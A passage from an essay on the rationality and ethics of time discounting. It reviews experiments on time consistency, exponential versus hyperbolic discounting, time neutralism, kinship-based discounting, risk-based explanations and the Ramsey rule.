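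On the first day, the sooner payment was either immediate or four weeks away. Four weeks later, the students chose again between an immediate payment and a delayed one, without seeing their earlier answers. A coin toss determined which decision about those two weeks would count. Halevy ran the experiment in regular classes so that students needed no special trip to collect the money and had less reason to fear they wouldn't be paid.

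The analysis covered 117 students. More than half were time consistent, but only three-quarters of the consistent students made stationary choices. About half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences. Because of the coin toss, some students might have repeated their earlier answers just to hedge, so Halevy ran a second version in which only the later decision counted and students didn't know beforehand what it would be. The results for the 59 students in that analysis were similar.

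Janssens, Kramer and Swart, in *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting* (2017), tested the same three conditions in rural Nigeria. They asked 240 participants to divide a gift of vouchers between an earlier and a later date, and waiting could make the vouchers worth more. Each participant first divided vouchers between the next day and a month's time, and also between two and three months' time. Two months later, they again divided vouchers between the next day and a month's time, which were now the same calendar dates as in their second division.

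Of these participants, 43.4 per cent broke time consistency, but only 24.2 per cent broke both time consistency and stationarity. The remaining 19.2 per cent were inconsistent although their choices on the first day were stationary, so by Halevy's result they must have broken time invariance. Janssens and colleagues found that this group had less access to informal credit than other participants and lost more wealth over time. Someone who has run short of cash since making a plan has good reason to take the money sooner, even if she cares as much as before about her later wellbeing.

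If people discounted hyperbolically, those who changed their minds as the payments drew near would mostly switch from the later payment to the sooner one. In *Four days later in Cincinnati* (2012), Read, Frederick and Airoldi followed people over time and found that they were as likely to switch to the later payment as to the sooner one.

All of these experiments used modest rewards over weeks or months, so they cannot show how people weigh wellbeing across decades, and some of the switching may be noise. But they show that a researcher cannot infer inconsistency from the curve that fits a person's answers on one day. Even if Goetz was right that reversals are errors, evidence of non-exponential discounting would not establish that people make those errors.

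### Callender's argument and his reasons for rejecting it

Callender constructed what he regards as the best argument for exponential discounting, and then rejected it. The argument holds that a rational person's preferences should be time consistent, because reversals leave her open to exploitation. They should also be time invariant, because position in time alone seems an arbitrary reason to care more or less about something, as the philosophers Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls held. By Halevy's result, preferences that meet both demands must be stationary, and stationarity combined with Fishburn and Rubinstein's other axioms implies exponential discounting.

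In his later paper, Callender derives both demands from the idea that time in itself should not matter to our preferences. If it doesn't matter where the present falls, a person's preferences should be time consistent, meaning that her ranking of two dated outcomes stays the same as the present moves. If calendar dates don't matter either, her preferences should also be time invariant.

One of his objections is that exploitation is a weak test of rationality. To profit from a person's changes of mind, someone must know when they will happen and at what prices, and she may never meet anyone who does. Suppose one person gives three successive periods weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and another gives them weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.24. Only the first person's weights are exponential. But if the periods are long enough, both people will die before the difference matters, and even if they live to see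 the third period, they may never meet anyone who offers them a bet that depends on it.

Callender also objects that people change. If a man explains that he bought a bright orange car because he wanted one ten years ago, he seems more strange than rational. One could reply that only a person's ultimate preferences need to stay fixed. Callender used to prefer coffee ice cream and now prefers chocolate, but he may always have wanted whichever flavour he would enjoy most. He answers that this makes the standard untestable, because one can always redescribe an inconsistent choice so that some deeper preference stays the same. That is a serious problem for an economist who wants to predict behaviour, but less so for someone who wants to know what a person ultimately values, since they are looking for those deeper preferences.

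Callender argues against time invariance on the grounds that we cannot separate time from what happens in it. People age, and they know roughly how long they will live. When he was young he drove a car so unreliable that he never filled the tank, and age gives people a similar reason to consider how long a new roof will outlast them. A defender of the argument can set such reasons aside and consider only preferences about time itself, but that means imagining a creature that doesn't age or expect to die. Callender doubts that such a creature's preferences tell us how we ought to discount.

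He allows that the exponential standard makes sense in some cases. Someone who sets an alarm at night can expect to be much the same person in the morning and to want the same income, so she has good reason to stick to her plan.

This argument is also hard to use in defense of a positive discount rate. If a position in time is an arbitrary reason for caring, preferring earlier to later seems arbitrary too. Callender notes that his two demands allow a rate of zero but don't require it, and that a stricter form of neutrality would require it. To keep a positive rate, a person must hold that coming earlier matters in itself, though neither the present moment nor the calendar does. This position is consistent, but the idea that made time invariance attractive gives it little support.

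### Consistent discounting with changing tastes

The objection that people change is weaker if we can separate their discounting from their tastes. Webb (2026) shows how to do this in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*. He starts from the fact that governments often keep a fixed schedule of discount rates while the officials who apply it change. In his model, the decision maker has a different utility function u_a at each date a, but the same discount function D for delays.

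To isolate D, Webb starts with two streams that the decision maker ranks equally. Each contains the same baseline outcome, one during an earlier interval and the other during a later one. He then replaces the baseline outcome in both streams with the same better outcome. If the decision maker now prefers the stream with the earlier improvement, the earlier interval has more weight. The gain in utility is the same in both streams, so only D affects the preference. One can repeat the test later, using whatever outcomes the decision maker then regards as better and worse.

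Webb calls preferences "time tradeoff consistent" if these comparisons between dated intervals never change as the date of decision moves. This condition puts no limit on how tastes may change, so a man who goes off coffee ice cream can violate Halevy's time consistency and still satisfy Webb's condition. Webb proves that, when D depends only on delay, the condition holds if and only if discounting is exponential. The exponential form again depends on treating all dates alike, as that assumption about D does.

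Some governments fail the test. The United States uses a constant rate of 2 per cent a year, but the United Kingdom uses 3.5 per cent for delays of up to 30 years, 3 per cent for delays of 31 to 75 years, and 2.5 per cent after that. Suppose a British official must choose between 100 units of benefit in 40 years and 103.2 units in 41. The extra year is discounted at 3 per cent, so she chooses to wait. Eleven years later, both dates are within 30 years, so the extra year is discounted at 3.5 per cent, and her successor prefers the 100 units, even with exactly the same tastes.

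Webb's result also bears on the objection that any parameter can be absorbed into a redefined utility function. In his model, comparisons between intervals determine D whatever the agent's tastes are, so D is more than a notational choice. This gives the parameter view some support, but not enough, because it shows only that an agent's discounting can stay the same while its tastes change. The parameter view needs the agent's values to stay the same while its discounting changes.

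### Whether a reversal is an error

Some agents do discount by delay along a non-exponential curve, and their preferences reverse over time. In reply to Yudkowsky's 2008 post, Wei Dai argued that even this is less serious than it sounds. Such an agent has different goals at different times, but its earlier and later selves don't have to fight, just as two people with different preferences don't have to. The selves can bargain, or one of them can make a commitment that a third party enforces.

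Wei Dai also doubted that both selves in Yudkowsky's example would pay their dollar. The 2009 self moves last, so the 2008 self can foresee that the later self will undo the switch, and has no reason to pay for it. Wei Dai added that the answer is less clear under timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's proposal that an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of the reasoning it shares with others. The earlier self might then have some bargaining power.

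Foresight stops the agent from paying twice, but it does not remove the conflict. In year 0 the hyperbolic agent above prefers 15 units in year 7, and it knows that by year 5 it will take the 10. It would give up to 0.21 units of present utility for a contract that binds it to wait. Similarly, people join savings plans that penalise them for stopping, which Rasmusen gives as an example of behaviour that non-exponential discounting can explain. The agent's year-5 self cannot negotiate the contract in year 0 and may be bound by terms it would have refused.

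So reversals have disadvantages, and an agent that foresees them has reason to avoid them, but they are not mathematical mistakes like believing that 1 + 1 = 3. The hyperbolic agent ranks the 15 units higher in year 0 and the 10 units higher in year 5. These rankings don't contradict each other, just as wanting coffee in the morning doesn't contradict not wanting it at night. A critic told Goetz to replace "mathematically wrong" with "bad if preference reversals are inherently bad." Goetz answered that this might be right and that he needed to think about it.

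His rule is sound for real mathematical errors, but it doesn't apply to non-exponential discounting. And as another commenter observed, exponential discounting and no discounting are not necessarily among our values just because neither is an error.

### The rate

An agent that accepts both time consistency and time invariance has to discount exponentially, but its yearly discount factor δ can still be any positive number. With δ = 0.5, it will always take 10 units now over 19 in a year, and it will never reverse a preference. With δ = 1.05, it is also consistent, but it gives later outcomes more weight and puts off every pleasure as long as it can.

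Preferences between single dated outcomes do not determine δ. Fishburn and Rubinstein showed that if such preferences satisfy their axioms, then for any δ between 0 and 1 there is a utility function that fits them. For example, the agent with δ = 0.9 prefers 10 units now to 12 in two years. If we square both δ and the utilities, δ becomes 0.81 and the utilities become 100 and 144. The later reward's discounted utility is then about 94.5, so the agent still prefers the earlier one. Squaring preserves every ranking of single dated outcomes, but it can change rankings of whole streams, because the square of a sum is not the sum of the squares.

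Economists mostly accept that consistency does not determine the discount rate. Rizzo and Whitman, in *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, observe that both neoclassical and behavioural economists treat inconsistent discount rates as the sign of irrationality, and do not object to a rate just for being nonzero. An agent with Yudkowsky's 5 per cent rate would rather spare one person from torture in 2100 than 160 people in 2200. It will keep this preference as 2100 approaches, so the preference is consistent, even if it is wrong for some other reason.

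## Can a preference for sooner be mistaken in itself?

An exponential discounter is consistent whatever its discount rate, so anyone who thinks it is mistaken has to object to what it prefers. Philosophers disagree about whether such an objection can succeed.

### Three verdicts on a cookie

Greene sorts the positions by asking two questions about cookies. An experimenter offers you one cookie now or two tomorrow, and you take the one, mainly because you get to eat it sooner. She then offers you one cookie in seven days or two in eight. You choose the two, because you have to wait a week anyway and the extra day no longer bothers you.

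Time neutralism is the view that nearness in time is never in itself a reason to care more about something. A time neutralist faults your first answer because you gave up a cookie just to avoid a day's wait. Most economists would object only when you give the second answer. They think that if avoiding a day's wait is worth a cookie now, it should be worth a cookie next week too, since in seven days you will be in the same position as today and will want the single cookie.

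Permissivism is the view that rationality allows any pattern of time preference, including an inconsistent one. A permissivist finds nothing wrong with either answer. You get less pleasure overall, but you get it sooner, as you wanted. Next week you will wish you had chosen the single cookie, and a day later you will be glad that you didn't. Your preferences do not conflict at any one moment.

Greene, a time neutralist, thinks the economists' position is the hardest to defend. If different people may discount at different rates, it is unclear why one person must keep the same rate for life. Economists can't borrow the neutralist's arguments, because those support a discount rate of zero. Greene compares doing so to defending a flat tax by quoting an anarchist who thinks all taxation is theft.

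Economists did not always hold this position. In 1871 the English economist W. S. Jevons proposed that a person should spread goods over time so that the product v × p × q is the same in every period. As Callender explains, v is the utility of a little more of the good, p is the probability of getting it, and q is the weight the person gives a future pleasure, as a fraction of the weight they would give it now. Suppose you have two slices of cake that are certain to keep, so p is 1. The first slice you eat on any day gives you 10 units of utility and the second gives you 6. If q is 1, you eat one slice today and one tomorrow, for a total of 20 instead of 16. If q is 0.5, tomorrow's slice counts for only 5, so you eat both today. Jevons thought a sensible person would take account of p but set q to 1.

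According to Greene, economists stopped judging the content of preferences and allowed themselves to criticise only inconsistent sets of them. But they still disliked discounting, so they objected to as much of it as they could on grounds of consistency. Callender suspects that they inherited a dislike specifically of steep discounting. Jevons's words fit Greene's account better, since he wrote that "time should have no influence", which rules out even mild discounting.

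### The argument from arbitrariness

Critics of impatience have made two charges. The first is that impatient people misjudge the size of later pleasures. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates compares the pull of immediate pleasure to the way nearby objects look larger. The economist Arthur Pigou blamed a defective "telescopic faculty", and Frank Ramsey, who called discounting ethically indefensible, attributed it to weakness of imagination. If they are right, an impatient person is making a factual mistake about how good the later pleasure will be.

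Sidgwick and Rawls had a different complaint, which applies even to someone who sees the later pleasure at its full size and still gives it less weight. Sidgwick held that my feelings next year should matter to me as much as my feelings next minute, if I could be equally sure of both. Rawls wrote that a mere difference in time is "not a rational ground for having more or less regard" for something. More recently, David Brink has argued that it should make no difference in itself when benefits and harms fall within a life, and Meghan Sullivan that a prudent person's preferences ignore arbitrary differences. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, sets out the argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

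1. A rational agent's preferences do not respond to arbitrary differences.
2. Whether an experience comes soon or much later is an arbitrary difference.
3. An agent that prefers sooner for its own sake responds to that difference.
4. So that preference is irrational.

A difference between two things is arbitrary, in this sense, if it gives no reason to prefer one to the other. People who prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla usually have a reason, because they enjoy the taste more. Eating a cookie today rather than later doesn't make it taste better, so the timing alone doesn't provide that reason.

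Greene adds that people who discount prefer a worse life "by their own lights". But the life is worse only if we count every year equally, and by a discounter's own weights it is better. Greene's charge therefore assumes that equal weights are right, which the argument from arbitrariness was meant to establish. Podgorski reaches a similar conclusion about arguments from self-interest in general. People aren't irrational if they sacrifice some of their wellbeing to make beautiful art, so a critic still has to explain why they would be irrational to sacrifice some of it to have things sooner.

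Yudkowsky, in *Against Discount Rates* (2008), applies the idea to different people. He calls putting this year's poor family ahead of next year's "pure discrimination", no better than discriminating between black and white people. He suspects that discounting seems acceptable only because it favors those of us alive today. If people from the past were still around and counted for more than we did, we would object.

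This comparison is strong, but it is about injustice rather than irrationality. A racist may be consistent and get what he wants, and we object because he wrongs other people. When a woman neglects her own old age, she wrongs nobody else, unless her later self counts as another person. So we could agree with Yudkowsky about the two families and still see nothing wrong with taking the cookie.

### Can reason condemn a preference?

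The most direct reply to the argument from arbitrariness is that an agent's basic preferences need no outside justification. David Hume held that a preference is contrary to reason only if it rests on a false belief or leads to ill-chosen means. He applied this even to preferring "my own acknowledged lesser good to my greater", which is close to what the time neutralist accuses people of doing. On this view, a utility function describes what an agent wants, and there is no further standard by which the function itself could be wrong.

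Hume's followers can still criticise preferences that cannot all be satisfied together, such as preferring apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples. Someone who prefers apples to oranges for no reason has no such conflict. Sullivan describes the ban on arbitrary preferences as an elementary requirement of consistency. Podgorski replies that it is a demand for justification, and I think the fruit example shows he is right.

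A milder reply comes from Lowry and Peterson, who allow that there can be reasons for preferences but think that some grounds are neutral, neither supporting a preference nor counting against it. In Callender's example, someone can choose opera tickets for this month or next, all else being equal, and feels inclined to go this month. That seems harmless because the opera-goer is only breaking a tie and loses nothing. Someone who takes the cookie now, however, ends up with one fewer. One could therefore accept nearness as a tie-breaker and still object to accepting less in order to have it sooner.

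To see how far the permissive replies extend, Podgorski imagines Garfield, who hates being in pain on Mondays. Pain feels the same to him on every day of the week. Yet he would rather have an operation without anaesthetic next Tuesday than the same operation with anaesthetic next Monday, and he is relieved to learn that a childhood accident he had forgotten happened on a Tuesday. Garfield weights outcomes by their date, so his preferences do not reverse and nobody can exploit him. The case adapts one of Derek Parfit's, about a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Sharon Street also uses "coherent eccentrics" to test whether an odd but consistent concern can be an error.

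Most people feel that something has gone wrong with Garfield, but it is hard to say what. On one popular theory of wellbeing, a person's life goes better when they get what they want. Garfield wants his pain to fall on Tuesdays, so the theory implies that Tuesday pain is in one respect better for him, which gives him a reason to prefer it. Restricting the theory to informed desires about one's own life doesn't exclude his preference, since he knows all the facts and the pain is his. His preference may have begun without a reason, but he could now hold it because satisfying it makes his life go better.

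We must either say that Garfield is making a mistake, and give up the theories on which his wanting something is enough to justify it, or keep those theories and accept that he is merely unusual. Parfit took the first course. Podgorski leaves the decision to the reader, but the case does make one compromise look unattractive. It would be strange to hold that Garfield's preference about Mondays can be rational but a preference for sooner cannot, when almost everyone shares the preference for sooner and he is alone in caring about Mondays.

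### Does anyone prefer sooner for its own sake?

Callender avoids this choice by denying that the argument from arbitrariness applies to real people, for whom waiting always brings other changes, such as ageing. He suspects that the laws of nature tie ageing and decay to the direction of time. If so, they could be separated from it only in worlds unlike ours. If all of history were moved forward by a year, so that everything that happened in 2019 happened in 2020 instead, that should make no difference to anyone's preferences, but only because it amounts to renaming the years. Any change that does more than this brings differences that people have reason to care about.

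Rizzo and Whitman argue that people compare meals, films and evenings with friends at different times, not amounts of utility in the abstract. They conclude that a rate of time preference for utility itself is "a chimera".

Greene answers that a preference can be partly arbitrary. If someone prefers a fish and chip shop only because it is more likely to give them food poisoning, their preference is irrational. If they add that the shop is also cheaper, wanting the food poisoning is still irrational. This would be true even if nobody had ever chosen a shop for the food poisoning alone. In the same way, the neutralist objects to nearness as a reason for taking the cookie, whatever other reasons go with it.

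I think Greene wins this exchange, but the victory is limited. Greene accepts that no experiment has yet shown whether nearness itself is among people's reasons, though introspection makes it plausible that it is. If nearness turns out never to be anyone's reason, time neutralists will be right about a mistake that nobody makes, and there will be no pure time preference to classify as a value or a parameter.

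### Caring more about people who are close

Another defence of discounting starts from partiality. Most of us think it is permissible to care more about our own children than about strangers. Perhaps people in the near future, including our own future selves, are closer to us in a way that also justifies caring more about them.

The usual argument for discounting one's own future comes from Parfit, who thought that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and character. These connections tend to weaken over time, so you may have less reason to care about the person you will be in thirty years. Rizzo and Whitman even say that discounting a distant future self may be no more irrational than discounting a stranger.

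This justifies discounting only while the connections weaken. Podgorski mentions someone facing a hormonal disturbance that will change their personality for a week. They will be more like themselves next month than tomorrow, so by this reasoning they should care more about next month. He also doubts that weaker connections justify caring less about pain. Suppose Jekyll needs a painful operation and must also take a pill that will give him a different personality, and no memory of his past, for a day. The operation will last one hour if he has it before taking the pill and two hours if he has it while the pill is working. If Jekyll could discount the pain of a self so unlike him, he might reasonably choose the two hours. Podgorski thinks he should obviously choose the one hour, and it is hard to disagree, since Jekyll will still mind being in pain after he changes, even if his ambitions may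 then mean little to him.

Even if the defence works, it does not support exponential discounting. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, calls it the best justification there is, but argues that the standard version leads to a form of discounting that others can exploit. As Podgorski describes the argument, the trouble is that different connections fade at different speeds. Suppose half of your concern for your future self depends on memories that fade by half every year, and the other half on traits that take ten years to fade by half. Then

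D(t) = ½ × 0.5^t + ½ × 0.5^(t/10)

Your concern falls by 28 per cent in the first year but by only 7 per cent in the eleventh, when the memories are almost gone and only the slow-fading traits remain. If you restart the same curve each year, your preferences can reverse.

Partiality may be a better defence of discounting between generations. In *'The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿'?*, Mogensen examines what he calls discounting for kinship. We may care more about our children than about our grandchildren, and more about our grandchildren than about their grandchildren, so we may give each generation less weight than the one before it. The philosopher Simon Caney had objected that when a person lives doesn't make them more deserving or their needs more pressing, and can't reduce their moral status. Mogensen replies that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else without thinking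 that other people have a lower moral status. His reasons come from his relationship to her, and other people don't share them.

This is a good answer to the charge of discrimination, since we don't think a father is a bigot for saving his own daughter first. Parfit had two reservations. First, he denied that special relationships matter when we are inflicting grave harm, but Mogensen points out that most of us would find it much harder to divert a runaway trolley towards one person if that person were our own child. Second, he observed that kinship adds to the concern we owe everybody. Even our most distant descendants should therefore never count for less than strangers do today, so the discounting has to level off.

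That limits the rate. In a 2019 talk, *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta?*, Mogensen considers a rate of 1.5 per cent a year, which the economist William Nordhaus has used in work on climate change. Over 500 years, this rate reduces a person's weight by a factor of about 1,710. For our descendants at that date to count for at least as much as strangers do now, a living relative would have to count for at least as much as 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen thinks this requires too much loyalty to one's clan.

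Kinship also gives us no reason to discount between people who are equally unrelated to us. Much of the harm from climate change will fall on poor countries, where most people in rich countries have no family, now or in the future. Kinship therefore gives them no reason to favour today's poor over those born in a century. Mogensen suggests that humanity as a whole might have reasons that no individual has. He imagines two mothers who can rescue two of three drowning people, but only by working together. The three are each mother's son and a stranger to both women. Together the mothers have most reason to save the two sons, although neither has a reason of her own to prefer the other's son to the stranger. Everyone alive today might likewise have a joint reason to favour the next generation over later ones, because it contains all of their children.

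In all these cases, time stands in for something else. Suppose a woman gives people in the future less weight because they will be less closely related to her, and doctors freeze her daughter and will revive her in 300 years. The woman won't give her daughter the tiny weight that her discount function assigns to that date. She will make an exception, and won't feel that her values have changed. Her partiality to kin is one of her values, but her discount function is a parameter, a rough way of applying that value. So the best moral defence of discounting favours the parameter view.

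Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends the stronger claim that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives. He imagines someone trapped in a bunker with two missiles who can disarm only one. One missile will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 in seventy years. Lloyd reports that many people would disarm the missile that fires first, even when he stipulates that the two target towns will be very similar.

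Surveys give this intuition a little support. When Shane Frederick asked people in 2003 how many lives a programme would have to save a century from now to be as good as saving 100 lives this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2 per cent a year. But 64 per cent of the people in his study said that a death from pollution next year and one in a hundred years were equally bad. Lloyd replies that two deaths can be equally bad even if we have a stronger duty to prevent the nearer one. Frederick worried that the question about saving lives might hint that later lives should count for less, and that people might doubt whether the later lives would really be saved. The same doubt may affect the bunker case, because it is hard to believe that nobody else will deal with a missile in seventy years.

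Lloyd explains why nearness matters by appealing to the events that a person can still affect. The person in the bunker and the residents of the first town in five days' time can affect almost all the same events. By the time the second missile fires, seventy years of those events will be over. Lloyd thinks that sharing responsibility for the same stretch of history is a relationship that can create special duties, as friendship and citizenship do. The comparison seems weak to me, because friends have a history together and these people may never hear of one another. Lloyd also accepts that the explanation doesn't cover animals or anyone else who has no moral duties.

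He also rejects exponential discounting, because at any constant rate one life today outweighs a billion lives far enough in the future. His discount function therefore levels off above zero, and he accepts that our duties will sometimes reverse as time passes.

### Distance in space

Time neutralists often compare time with space. The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued that a person's location in space has no bearing on whether they deserve our help, and asked why their location in time should be any different. Few people would say that a child's pain matters 5 per cent less for every hundred miles between us. We may find it harder to help a distant child, or know less about what the child needs, but those reasons are separate from the distance itself.

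Some philosophers dispute the premise. Frances Kamm has argued at length that distance in space does make a moral difference. Lloyd instead tries to show that his own view doesn't lead to spatial discounting. If you could save someone at a particular future moment, then anything they could affect from that moment on, you could affect from now, because no influence travels faster than light. The overlap between what they can affect and what you can affect is therefore everything they can affect, and for people saved at the same moment, it is just as large for someone on the far side of the world as for a neighbour.

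Callender points out that people do discount by distance in space. They care how far they live from a rubbish dump or a hiking trail because of smells, noise and roads. No economist extracts a pure rate of spatial preference from these choices or treats it as a personality trait. Callender thinks we should see discounting over time the same way, as the result of many particular reasons, some good and some bad. Although he and Kavka are on opposite sides, neither thinks distance itself matters.

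Time might still differ from space because the present moves. Some philosophers believe that time really passes, with events approaching us from the future and receding into the past. Others believe that "now", like "here", only marks where the speaker is. Podgorski finds that the first view does little to justify caring more about the future than the past. It seems to do even less to justify caring more about the near future than the distant future. If only the present exists, next week and next century are equally unreal. If the whole of history exists and the present is a special moment within it, both are equally outside that moment. At most, this view would justify a special concern for today, with D(0) = 1 and the same lower weight, say 0.5, for every later date. A person who discounted like that would want the cookie now but would not care whether a holiday came in one year or ten.

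The growing block theory of time might give us a reason to prefer earlier events. It holds that the past and present exist but the future doesn't, and that each event remains part of reality once it has happened. Bradley Saad argues that if a good event is better for having existed longer, then earlier good events are better than later ones. Someone who discounts consistently at a positive rate needs a reason to think that coming earlier matters in itself, and this argument would supply one. It also implies that we should be happier to learn that a good thing happened ten thousand years ago than that it happened yesterday. Podgorski replies that Saad confuses how long an event exists with how long it lasts, since an hour of pleasure contains an hour's worth of pleasure no matter how long ago it ended.

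The passage of time may even count against discounting. I may never visit a distant country, but I will reach the year I am now neglecting if I live long enough. Yudkowsky makes this point by saying that discrimination always seems easier to justify when you are not the victim, but that with time "you will be."

### Mistaken values and mistaken settings

Even if the time neutralists are right that it is a mistake to take the cookie because it comes sooner, discounting could still be part of an agent's values, because values can be mistaken. A bigot's contempt for foreigners may be unjustified, but it is part of what he cares about, and he would refuse a pill that cured him of it. A discount factor that is only a parameter can also be correct, as when an agent discounts by 10 per cent a year because it has a one-in-ten chance of dying each year.

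Whether an impatient woman's discounting is a value or a parameter depends on which of two old criticisms of impatience applies to her. If Pigou and Ramsey were right, she underestimates how much she will enjoy the later pleasure. Once she sees its true size, she will choose differently and say that this is what she wanted all along. Her discounting was then a badly set parameter, and even Hume could call it an error because it rested on a false belief. If Rawls's criticism applies instead, she sees the later pleasure accurately and still wants the earlier one more. Correcting her would mean changing what she wants, so her discounting is a value, though a mistaken one.

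If Hume was right, only the first kind of mistake is possible. A woman who knows all the facts, has thought the matter over and still prefers sooner simply values having things sooner. Anyone who wanted to preserve her values would have to preserve that one too, just as they would have to preserve a person's dislike of Mondays.

If Rawls was right, Yudkowsky has a reason to leave out her discounting, but he can no longer say that he has kept all her values. CEV is based on what people would want if they knew more, so he might hope that she would then give up discounting. But she may already know Rawls's argument and still want the cookie now.

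## Can human discounting be explained without a preference for sooner?

Someone who takes one cookie now over two tomorrow may just distrust the experimenter, expect a large lunch tomorrow, or find tomorrow's pleasure hard to picture. The more of human discounting these reasons explain, the less remains to be classified as either a value or a parameter.

### The chance of losing the reward

Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, describe a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen, while a flock of crows may arrive at any moment and eat them all. Suppose the danger is constant, so that the chance of losing the fruit in any short interval dt is λ dt. The probability S(t) that the fruit survives to time t then falls in proportion to itself, dS/dt = −λS, and since S(0) = 1,

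S(t) = e^(−λt)

A bird that cares equally about all meals should multiply the value of later fruit by S(t). This is exponential discounting at the rate λ, and it involves no preference for sooner.

People's answers in experiments often fit a hyperbolic curve better, and risk can produce that shape too. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considers an agent that does not know how dangerous its surroundings are. Let the agent believe that λ is exponentially distributed with mean k, so that low hazards are more probable than high ones. Averaging the chance of survival over all possible hazards gives

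∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

With k = 0.1 a year, a reward ten years away has a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.37 if the agent were certain that the hazard was 0.1. The curve flattens because a reward that has lasted ten years probably had a low hazard all along. Given survival to t, the expected hazard is k/(1 + kt), which falls from 10 per cent a year at the start to 5 per cent by year ten. The same averaging works for interest rates. The LessWrong post *Hyperbolic discounting is rational* cites work by J. Doyne Farmer and John Geanakoplos that derives hyperbolic discounting from uncertainty about future rates.

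Sozou's agent never reverses its preferences. In the earlier choice between 10 units in year 5 and 15 units in year 7, with k = 1, the agent prefers the 15 in year 0, as the hyperbolic discounter did. If it reaches year 5 with both rewards intact, the chance that the later one will last two more years is (1/8)/(1/6), or 75 per cent, so the 15 units count for 11.25 and the agent still waits. When a single danger threatens both rewards, surviving to year 5 raises both values by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. Contrary to what Dasgupta and Maskin argue, the agent does not become more determined to wait as the date approaches. Halevy's *Diminishing Impatience* (2005) also describes the agent's choices as time consistent. An unknown hazard can therefore explain a hyperbolic curve but not why people abandon their plans.

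Halevy shows more generally that a time-consistent agent with a pure time preference of ρ and a hazard of λ(t) discounts at a total rate of ρ + λ(t). Its impatience diminishes with delay exactly when the hazard falls. But the human risk of death rises with age after childhood. Halevy's answer is that people differ in frailty and do not know how frail they are. Someone who lives for many years learns that she is probably sturdier than she feared, and if this outweighs the effect of ageing, her expected hazard falls. Doubts about other people may matter more over short delays. If a stranger promises me money in a week, I may suspect that I will never see it, but if he would keep his promise for a year, he would probably keep it for another week.

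*A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* makes clear that Sozou's explanation leaves no role for a dislike of waiting. Sozou assumes that a delayed reward is worth its full expected value. His derivation therefore shows that risk could produce the whole curve, but it gives no evidence that risk does.

Dasgupta and Maskin explain reversals by uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. Suppose the blackbird can watch only one of two bushes. The raspberries are worth 10 and will be ripe by day 5, and the blackberries are worth 13 and will be ripe by day 10. Each crop has an 8 per cent chance of ripening on each earlier day, and the hazard from crows is 10 per cent a day. At the start, the raspberries have an expected value of 6.8 and the blackberries 7.5, so the bird watches the blackberries. If neither crop has ripened early by day 5, the raspberries are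 worth 10 and the blackberries only 9.4, because five of the days on which the blackberries might have ripened early have gone, so the bird does better by switching to the raspberries.

An urge that suits such cases can mislead when the dates are fixed. Someone saving for Christmas knows when it is, yet may be tempted to spend the money on a summer holiday. Dasgupta and Maskin note that people learn to resist by putting the money in accounts they cannot easily draw on. In experiments, even pigeons learn to commit themselves to the patient choice. People who restrain an urge this way treat it as a rule of thumb that does not fit their present circumstances.

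Risk also gives governments a reason to discount. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, defends discounting future wellbeing to account for possible events that a policy model leaves out, as long as those events would make the choice of policy irrelevant to everything afterwards. Human extinction is the usual example. If its chance is 0.1 per cent a year, a benefit a century away has about 0.9 times the weight of the same benefit today. Mintz-Woo accepts that this discounts for something that correlates with time, not for time itself.

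### Growth and the return on investment

People may also discount because they expect to be richer later. The Ramsey rule, named after Frank Ramsey, states the relation:

r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the rate at which people discount consumption, ρ is pure time preference, and g is the growth rate of consumption. In a simple market without risk, r equals the interest rate. The term η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Doubling what a person consumes halves the value to them of another dollar if η = 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η = 2.

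Suppose a woman cares equally about this year and next (ρ = 0), has η = 2, and will see her consumption grow by 2 per cent, from 100 to 102. An extra dollar next year will do less for her because she will be richer. It is worth (100/102)² as much to her as a dollar now, or about 96 cents, so she will lend a dollar only if she gets back about $1.04. None of that 4 per cent interest comes from a preference for sooner. Cowen (2007) writes in *Caring about the Distant Future* that we can discount for future wealth "without using a separate discount rate for time".

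This undermines Goetz's calculation about the galaxy, which took its discount rate of about 6.9 per cent a year from investment returns. If consumption grows at 2 per cent, the Ramsey rule divides that return as follows:

| η | Part due to growth (ηg) | Part left for ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 4% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 6% | 0.9% |

If η is about 3.5, ρ is zero, so the same return is compatible with either a steep pure time preference or none.

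The answer also depends on which investment one looks at. Quiggin (2007), in *Discounting the future, yet again*, argues that there is no single market rate, and that high-grade bonds have averaged only about 1 to 2 per cent. If the return and growth are both 2 per cent and η = 1, then ρ is zero, and a higher η would make it negative. Riskier investments tend to pay more, but part of the extra return compensates investors for the chance of a loss. The rates officials use to evaluate public projects are no better as evidence. Quiggin observes that these are often as high as 8 or 10 per cent, and that they work reasonably well because engineers' forecasts tend to be too optimistic. A high rate offsets some of that optimism.

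Returns also depend on which investments are available. In the discussion of *Concerns with longtermism*, a commenter imagines someone discovering an investment with a real return of over 100 per cent. A donor might then have reason to invest this year and save more lives next year. But the discovery would not make a life saved next year half as valuable as one saved today.

The economist Robin Hanson argues that people's actions show how little they care about the far future, since few will invest now to prevent distant harms. In reply to Yudkowsky's 2008 post against discount rates, he added that we neglect the past too. Many of the dead wanted later generations to remember and revere them, and we mostly don't, even though we could do so without changing the past. Another reader of that post argued from markets that if people discounted at less than the going interest rate, they would lend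 more, and the rate would fall.

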